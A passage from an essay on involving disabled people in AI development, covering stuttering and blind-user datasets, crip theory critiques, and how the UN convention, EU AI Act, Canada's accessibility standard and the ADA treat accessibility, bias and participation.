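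A company could train the same model on the old labels and the new ones and compare the results, but each model would probably do better when scored against the kind of labels it had learned from. A fairer test would measure something that doesn't depend on the labels, such as how often a voice assistant interrupts people who stutter. The new labels are probably better, given who made them, but without such a test nobody knows by how much. People who stutter don't always agree on labels, and Tang, Li and Wu found that they and speech therapists often perceived the same recording differently.

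Captions are a case where sharing the decision changes what counts as an error. Many captioning systems leave out repeated words and sounds by default. According to *Cripping AI*, many people who stutter want the option of captions that keep them, because these make stuttering seem normal and reflect who they are. Suppose somebody says:

"I I I want to to book a flight."

When a person who stutters says a six-word sentence in nine words, a caption's error rate depends on which version counts as correct. If it is the fluent sentence, a caption with all nine words has three extra words and an error rate of 3/6, or 50%. If it is what the person actually said, the same caption has no errors, and the fluent version is missing three words and has an error rate of 3/9, or 33%. An engineer can't work out which text to aim for by collecting more recordings. People who stutter have the strongest claim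 to make that choice for captions of their own speech.

The purpose of the labels shifted similarly. When people who stutter reviewed labels for particular uses, some cared less about whether the system identified each stutter correctly than about whether captions made listeners more aware of stuttering. A project that began with the clinical aim of counting stutters would not have measured listeners' awareness.

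Blind people also contributed to the VizWiz dataset by taking photographs and asking questions about them, but sighted crowdworkers decided the answers. Tang, Li and Wu cite research in which the crowdworkers and in-house experts disagreed more than 40% of the time about whether a photograph had privacy or quality problems. All the annotators gave the same answer to only 9% of the questions.

Another group of researchers asked blind people what they wanted to know about products and relabelled existing datasets to match. Systems often leave out information that blind people consider crucial, such as the nutrition label on a package. The researchers also found that a sighted person can often still identify the brand in a blurred or badly framed photograph. Deleting such photographs as unusable would have meant judging them by sighted people's standards. *Cripping AI* describes these changes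 but gives no error rates from before and after them, so they are evidence that blind people's decisions alter a dataset, but not that the resulting tools work better.

In navigation software, the choice of objective can matter more than the data. Many systems treat the widest open space as the best route because it has the fewest obstacles. But blind people often use objects along the way to tell where they are, so an empty route can be harder for them to follow. Training on more routes would only make the system better at finding empty ones. A blind person in the meeting where the team set the objective could have corrected it.

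Recordings have therefore produced large, measured gains in a field where almost everyone agrees that the goal is to get the words right. Shared decisions seem to matter most where the goal is in doubt and an error rate may measure the wrong thing. Recordings and shared decisions also depend on each other. If an engineer has already cut the silences out of the recordings, choosing a better goal later won't restore them.

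### Objections and replies

Participation can be tokenistic, but some of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees defended limited forms of it, and one argued that two hours are better than none. Delgado and colleagues disagree when a project exploits people's input or lets a company present itself as participatory without giving anything up. That seems right when a company uses the sessions to deflect criticism. But a single session that uncovers a barrier can still be worthwhile if the company doesn't present it as shared decision-making. A simple safeguard is to tell participants beforehand which decisions are still open, and afterwards what they changed.

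Audits led by disability organisations are a stronger safeguard, because the company doesn't choose the questions. The Canadian site inclusivedesign.ca recommends them and mentions audits of admissions and exam-monitoring tools. But it warns of "audit-washing" if auditors lack independence, money or a regulator to enforce their findings.

Disabled people often do the work of participation unpaid. The Speech Accessibility Project pays the equivalent of about $26 an hour, and CP Resource's *Speech Accessibility Project* notes that caregivers can earn up to $90. That is reasonable for a one-off task, but few people could read aloud for 92 hours to adapt a system to their own speech. *Cripping AI* also objects that personalisation moves responsibility from companies to disabled users. Pooled recordings partly answer this objection, since the people in Nguyen and colleagues' table benefited without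 having recorded anything for that model. However, pooled data was not enough for the speakers who were understood worst, so some personal recordings may be unavoidable. Companies could at least keep these recordings short and learn from corrections that people make anyway.

The work can be distressing, for example when people listen to their own stutter to label it. StammerTalk used interviewers from the stuttering community, which made this easier for many participants, and some found the recording rewarding. But not every project has an existing community to draw on.

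A further objection is that one person can't speak for a varied group. Among people who stutter, those who repeat words are more likely to get captions containing things they never said, while those who get stuck are more likely to be cut off. A company that consulted one person who repeats words might fix its captions but not the cut-offs. Companies could recruit people by how a system might fail them instead of by diagnosis, and record disagreements instead of averaging them. Newman-Griffis, Swenor and colleagues (2024), in *Disability data futures*, recommend seeking out people whose disabilities differ as much as possible, along with their care networks and organisations. This would still miss rare conditions, but the alternative is usually a team that represents none of them.

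Meetings and tools can exclude the disabled people a team has invited. In a video call, a blind participant may prefer to keep the camera off while a deaf participant needs to see faces, and both may have to cope with faulty captions. Data tools create worse barriers. Smits, Weru and colleagues (2025), in *Ten simple rules for making biomedical data resources accessible*, report critical accessibility faults on 99.1% of 3,112 biomedical data portals and note that a screen reader user needs 10,000 keystrokes to go through a table of 100 rows and 100 columns. A blind person could therefore join a project as a co-designer and be unable to examine its data. The remedy is ordinary accessibility work, such as adding keyboard controls and smaller tables that users can filter. A team has to do this work before the first meeting, and it would also make it easier to hire disabled data scientists.

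Companies may not want outsiders to see an unreleased product, and recruiting disabled people for each test can take longer than the schedule allows. A standing panel would deal with much of this. Its members could sign confidentiality agreements and receive a regular fee, and the company could call on them within days. The panel would need new members from time to time, because permanent members may get used to the company's products and stop noticing what confuses a newcomer.

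Confidentiality matters to participants too. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how people who stutter want their speech data governed. The risks they list include leaks of health information and disclosing, without consent, that someone stutters. Voices are hard to anonymize. The Speech Accessibility Project doesn't recruit in Illinois, its home state, or in Texas or Washington, because of those states' privacy laws.

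Involving affected people is hardest with general-purpose models. The developer of a large language model doesn't know whether customers will use it to screen job applicants or write shopping lists, so it can't involve everyone the model might affect. Delgado and colleagues doubt that methods for small projects, such as workshops about one feature, would work for decisions about enormous training datasets. Many people contribute to these models through the writing that developers train on, but this gives them no influence.

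Later participation can make up for some of this. Nguyen and colleagues halved a general recogniser's errors by retraining it on disabled people's recordings, so a company that builds a product on somebody else's model doesn't have to accept its faults. The company needs enough access to retrain the model, though, and can't easily undo the developer's earlier decisions. Developers could discuss some of those decisions with disabled people before knowing how the model will be used. For example, cutting silences out of training recordings affects people who stutter in every product built on the model, and a developer could ask them about it once. The same is true of filters that discard unusual speech as noise.

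### Accessible AI, or a say in what gets built

Most of the work described so far tries to make AI accessible, with better data, testing and co-design. *Cripping AI* argues that this is not enough. "Crip" is a slur that some disabled people have reclaimed, and the paper draws on crip theory, a branch of disability scholarship that questions the idea of a normal body or mind. It makes three demands of AI developers:

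- Examine who decides what counts as a disability or a deficit, and don't assume that the goal is to make people act as if they had none.
- Treat knowledge that comes from living with a disability as expertise, instead of using non-disabled people's answers as the standard.
- Recognise the work disabled people do to make things accessible, and check whether a system adds to it.

Sign language technology is the paper's clearest example. Inventors have repeatedly presented gloves that translate American Sign Language by sensing the shape of the hand. Deaf people objected that the gloves miss facial expressions and body movement, which carry much of the meaning. They also objected that the deaf person has to wear the equipment while the hearing person does nothing. Better data from deaf signers would have improved the gloves but would not have resolved either objection.

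Tang, Lin and colleagues also criticise systems that learn from hearing interpreters. In a survey of more than 10,000 deaf signers in China, fewer than 10% could fully understand the sign language interpretation on television, partly because the interpreters follow Chinese grammar. A translation system that matched those interpreters perfectly could still fail most deaf viewers. The paper suggests building dictionaries for signers or tools that help hearing people learn to sign.

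It doesn't give disabled people a formal right to veto a system or offer a procedure for deciding. But its argument leads toward such a right, because a group that may question a system's purpose must sometimes be able to conclude that nobody should build it. In *Disability data futures*, Rupa Valdez, a disabled researcher, similarly wants communities to help decide which problems AI should address.

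People who disagree may accept all of these points, but they argue that disabled people face barriers now and that imperfect improvements help. Smits and colleagues advise developers to pursue progress instead of perfection, because waiting to fix everything at once leaves tools inaccessible. Loughrey and colleagues accept many of the criticisms of sign language technology but conclude that they are reasons to develop it responsibly, not to stop. Someone with severe dysarthria who can't dictate a message may care much more about a ten-point improvement in accuracy than about who set the project's goals.

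A veto also raises the problem of who would exercise it. Disabled people disagree about technology as much as anyone else. A Deaf organisation might reject signing avatars because it expects hospitals to use them as a cheap replacement for interpreters, while a deaf person who needs information at three in the morning might prefer an avatar to nothing. Tang, Lin and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. They note that none of them is deaf or blind, although one stutters, and that not all disabled people want to be called "crip".

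The dispute matters less for tools that people can choose to use or ignore. If a recogniser for dysarthric speech is bad, its users can stop using it, and a veto by an organisation would take that choice away from them. The case for giving disabled people a say over whether to build a system is much stronger when an institution uses it on people who can't refuse, as with software that marks down applicants for avoiding eye contact. In such cases, better data may do harm by making a system with a mistaken goal look more accurate.

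For many disputed systems, it may be more useful to decide on particular uses than on the technology as a whole. Deaf people could accept signing avatars for train announcements but reject them for medical consultations, where a mistake can cause injury and a human interpreter can notice confusion. Loughrey and colleagues want public authorities to involve deaf and hard-of-hearing representatives when deciding whether to replace interpreters. This would give deaf and hard-of-hearing people influence over the decision they fear most, even if they had no part in designing the avatars.

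## What laws and standards require

Ethics by design is voluntary. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the EU's AI Act, the Canadian standard CAN-ASC-6.2, and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) each cover at least part of three tasks: producing a result that disabled people can use, checking for bias, and involving disabled people in the work. None of them legally requires a company to do all three.

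| Instrument | Accessible result | Search for bias | Involvement of disabled people | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN convention | Governments must promote it | Governments must ban discrimination | Governments must consult disabled people's organisations | Criticism from a UN committee |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Compulsory from December 2027 or August 2028 | Compulsory from the same dates | Only in voluntary codes | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
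| CAN-ASC-6.2 | Part of the standard | Part of the standard, with separate results for disabled people | Part of the standard, including paid testing | None, unless a contract or regulation refers to it |
| ADA, employment rules | Employers must make adjustments for individuals | No duty to search, but a ban on tests that unjustifiably screen people out | None | Complaints, lawsuits and damages |

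### The UN convention

Article 4(3) of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) obliges governments to consult disabled people closely and involve them actively in laws, policies and other decisions that concern them. Governments must do this through organisations that represent disabled people, so consulting a few individuals isn't enough. General Comment No. 7 (2018), from the UN expert committee that monitors the convention, treats participation as a general obligation that applies across the whole treaty.

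Almost every country has ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, and the EU is also a party. The United States signed it in 2009 but never ratified it. Under the convention, a ministry that orders software to assess benefit claims would arguably have to consult disabled people's organisations, but the company that writes the software would have to do so only if its contract with the ministry required it.

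Article 9 of the convention also contains an early version of accessibility by design. It commits governments to promoting accessible technology at an early stage of development, when accessibility costs least. But the committee has little power over a government that does nothing. It can criticise the government in periodic reviews and, if the country has accepted an additional protocol, consider complaints from individuals, but it can't fine anyone. Disability organisations can use Article 4(3) to object to the way a state writes an AI law, but the article gives them no right to take part in a company's design meetings.

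### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include tools listed in Annex III, such as those that screen job applicants, assess claims for public benefits or score borrowers. Under Annex I, they also include safety components in products such as medical devices. Most chatbots and voice assistants are not high-risk, so the accessibility and bias duties don't apply to them.

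The duties for hiring tools should have started on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, along with those for the other uses in Annex III. The duties for products in Annex I were postponed to 2 August 2028. According to the regulation's preamble, the duties were postponed because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready.

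*Article 16* requires providers, meaning companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to ensure that the system meets accessibility requirements in accordance with two directives. The Web Accessibility Directive covers the websites and apps of public bodies, and the European Accessibility Act covers certain consumer products and services. The duty keeps its original wording in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces.

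Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act*, a law firm's analysis, treats the provision as more than a cross-reference to the directives. That seems the better reading. A provider might argue that the duty adds nothing for a private employer's hiring tool, which is on neither directive's list, but the duty would then have no effect on many of the systems it names. The Act's preamble also refers to access for "everyone potentially affected by or using AI technologies", which should include job applicants as well as recruiters. A team following Dainow and Brey could count only recruiters as end-users and leave applicants out.

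Even on this reading, the requirements mainly concern the interface. An applicant should get captions and labelled buttons, but a model that lowers scores for long pauses might still comply.

*Article 10* requires providers to use training and test data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete. They must also examine the data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and take steps against them. EU law already bans disability discrimination in employment, so a provider of hiring tools can't legitimately ignore disability. However, the article doesn't list specific groups or set a minimum sample size, so a provider could decide that speech data from 10,000 people, 17 of them with dysarthria, is sufficiently representative.

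The amendments eased a conflict that Dainow and Brey left unresolved, between collecting little personal data and checking for bias. EU privacy law treats information about disability as health data, which companies may use only in limited circumstances. Since July 2026, a new Article 4a has allowed providers and users of all kinds of AI systems to process such data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must restrict access to the data, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and show that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work. They also can't pass it to other parties, so a disability organisation that wanted to verify the results would probably have to rely on the company's summary. Article 4a doesn't require providers or users of systems that aren't high-risk to look for bias.

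The Act covers disabled people's involvement only in Article 95, on voluntary codes of conduct. The codes may cover "the establishment of inclusive and diverse development teams", the participation of stakeholders in design, and harm to vulnerable people, including poor accessibility for disabled people. The EU and its member states must encourage such codes, but companies can ignore them without penalty. The 2026 regulation changed only the article's paragraph on the needs of smaller companies. Dainow and Brey also recommend consulting stakeholders, so the Act adds almost nothing to the voluntary procedure on this point.

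A provider that breaches the accessibility or data duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. These fines are a much stronger incentive than anything in ethics by design, but they leave two large gaps.

The first concerns older systems. If a company puts a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only once it significantly changes the design. Selling a single copy by then gives later copies of the same model the same exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private employer could therefore keep using an inaccessible tool from 2027 for years.

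The other gap concerns machinery, such as warehouse robots, which the 2026 regulation moved out of the Act's main duties. The European Commission has to write replacement rules into machinery law by August 2028. Those rules must reflect the Act's data and bias duties but need not reflect Article 16, which contains the accessibility duty. A warehouse worker who can't use a robot's touchscreen may have to rely on employment law instead.

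The EU AI Act already helps some disabled people by banning AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and probably covers interview software that interprets a lack of eye contact as nervousness. Such a ban can protect autistic applicants even if the company has no autistic employees and no data on autistic applicants.

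### Canada's standard

Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) goes much further on involving disabled people. The Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto prepared the draft, according to the centre's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems Standard*. Its director, Jutta Treviranus, chaired the 17-member committee that developed the final text. Members came from universities, companies such as Adobe, and disability organisations including the European Disability Forum. Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal government body, requires at least 30% of the experts on its committees to be disabled, and pays disabled people for taking part.

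| Stage | What the organisation must do to comply | Disabled people's part |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Assess the effects on disabled people and publish its intention to use AI | Take part in the assessment; their national organisations receive the notice |
| Data | Check whether each dataset suits each task | Help decide whether it does |
| Design and development | Include accessibility and equity from the outset | Give feedback on all design decisions |
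| Testing | Test accessibility before use and report separate results for disabled people | Test the system for fair pay |
| Buying a system | Have neutral experts verify it and reserve the right to end the contract | Give feedback and help assess the impact |
| Use | Offer an equivalent alternative, keep a public register of harms and stop a system that no longer meets the criteria | Choose the alternative, report harms and help set the limits of acceptable risk |

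In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The standard requires involving disabled people in decisions throughout a system's life, but only recommends recruiting them as employees and committee members. It also requires the tools that engineers use to build AI to be accessible, so that disabled people can do any of the jobs involved. This would help a blind data scientist who can't read the team's tables with a screen reader.

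The standard also covers statistical discrimination, which it defines as the harm done when an organisation applies statistical reasoning to people far from the average. Representative data can't solve this problem, because disabled people often remain outliers even in proportional data. Organisations therefore must not subject them to AI-assisted decisions without their informed consent and an equivalent alternative. An applicant could ask for a person to make the decision, or to supervise the AI and verify its result. Everyone affected has this choice, so an applicant wouldn't have to disclose a stammer to use it.

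These rules would give the interview tool's team several chances to discover that the recorder cuts people off. But the standard calls for testing by "relevant" disabled people, and someone still has to realise that people who stammer are relevant. An organisation must also seek feedback but need not follow it, so it could meet several of the requirements with tokenistic consultation. Outsiders have more influence over the limits on acceptable risk, which the organisation must set together with disability organisations.

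The standard is not binding by itself. Baker Botts' *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence*, another law firm's analysis, stresses that the obligations are broad but that no Canadian authority can enforce them. Accessibility Standards Canada could recommend the standard to the minister responsible for the Accessible Canada Act, and a buyer could make compliance a condition of a contract. A government department that buys hiring software would be a good place to start, because the supplier would have to meet the terms to make the sale. The standard came out in December 2025, so companies have had little time to show whether they can follow it.

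### US law and two hiring disputes

The ADA applies whatever method an employer uses, although it doesn't mention AI. Employers with at least 15 staff may not use tests or criteria that screen out disabled people, or tend to, unless these are related to the job and necessary for the business. A test must measure the skill in question rather than an applicant's impaired hearing or speech, unless the employer needs to measure hearing or speech. An applicant can request a reasonable accommodation, such as captions.

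These rules suit disability better than a comparison of averages does, because a test that wrongly screens out a single disabled person can break the law, and proving it doesn't require finding 250 people with the same impairment. However, the ADA doesn't require a company to look for such faults before using a tool, or to consult anyone. Employers also generally can't ask applicants whether they are disabled before offering them a job, which protects applicants but makes bias in real applications harder to detect.

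Applicants therefore usually have to discover the problem themselves, and *Mobley v. Workday* shows how long that can take. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him (WFTV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). A federal judge has refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, June 2026). The judge had also called the company's argument that California's civil rights laws didn't apply "odd" (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

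No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. On 10 November 2026, the company asked the judge to stop applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings. In one, Workday opposes nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. In the other, it asks the judge to break up the group pursuing the age claim. The court provisionally approved that group in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. The hearing on the second request is scheduled for 9 March 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

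Workday argues that it is only a vendor and made none of the hiring decisions. It says that two companies built the three features at issue, and that each customer turns them on and configures them. These arguments also make it harder to run a single case covering many employers. The disability claims may be the hardest to combine, because a tool can fail a blind applicant and an applicant with depression in unrelated ways.

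In the other dispute, civil rights groups filed a complaint in March 2025 against the software company Intuit and HireVue, which supplies an AI-based video interview platform. Public Justice (2025), one of the groups, said they filed it with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) concerns one applicant, D.K., and describes her as an Indigenous and Deaf woman who speaks with a deaf accent. She already worked for Intuit in customer service and sought promotion to seasonal manager, but she didn't get the job. HR Dive reports that she allegedly asked for human-made captions so that she could follow the instructions and questions.

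New England Biz Law Update (2025) reports that the complaint cites research in which speech recognition got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. Other researchers measured similar error rates for people with severe dysarthria. HireVue denies the allegations. Neither agency appears to have announced a decision, but the federal agency keeps such complaints confidential, so there may have been developments that aren't public.

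D.K. had also warned Intuit's accessibility team about the platform's potential effect on deaf applicants, according to the complaint. If that is right, the company had a disabled employee who knew about the risk and a team responsible for listening to her, but no rule that somebody had to act on the warning before using the tool. Canada's standard contains such rules, including a timetable for answering complaints and a duty to stop using a system that no longer meets the criteria. Under the ADA, Intuit would face a penalty afterwards if D.K. wins.

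### Paperwork or access

The European Parliament and the EU's member states were concerned about paperwork when they amended the AI Act, and the preamble to the amending regulation describes a compliance burden "heavier than expected". The original Act already let small companies submit simplified documentation, and the amendments extended this to somewhat larger ones. Organisations that have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights can now refer to their data protection assessment instead of repeating parts of it. The amendments also weakened the duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support their employees' knowledge of AI, but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

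A more serious objection than cost is that detailed duties can use up the time needed to provide access. Canada's standard calls for feedback on "all decisions" about a system's design. A small company makes hundreds of those, so it might send disability organisations a form every month and merely file the replies. Slow approval rules had a similar effect on research with disabled employees at the company that Moharana and colleagues studied. The public register of harms could also penalise careful companies, because a company that looks hard for faults will have more to publish than one that doesn't.

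Some of the required paperwork gives disabled people evidence they couldn't get otherwise. In Mobley v. Workday, the company says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age claim, and the applicants can't inspect the software. From December 2027, employers in the EU will have to tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. These systems must also keep logs. Such records would settle within days whether the software scored an applicant, which is the first question in a case like Mobley's.

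Companies can't meet some duties through paperwork alone, such as providing a human decision to an applicant who asks for one or paying a tester. These duties are easier to enforce than a general instruction to consider disability, because a disabled person outside the company can tell whether it has complied. The committee that wrote Canada's standard accepted that precise, testable specifications best support compliance, but it chose to regulate processes and outcomes because disabled people's needs vary and AI changes quickly. More precise technical guidance is to follow, and much of the standard's value will probably depend on it.

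The little evidence of compliance so far is not encouraging. Mills notes that New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, with fines of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found the city's enforcement weak. The required bias audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not disability, so even full compliance would not show whether a tool discriminates against deaf applicants. In October 2026, Connecticut took the simpler approach of barring employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. That rule creates no paperwork, but applicants still have to suspect discrimination and prove it.
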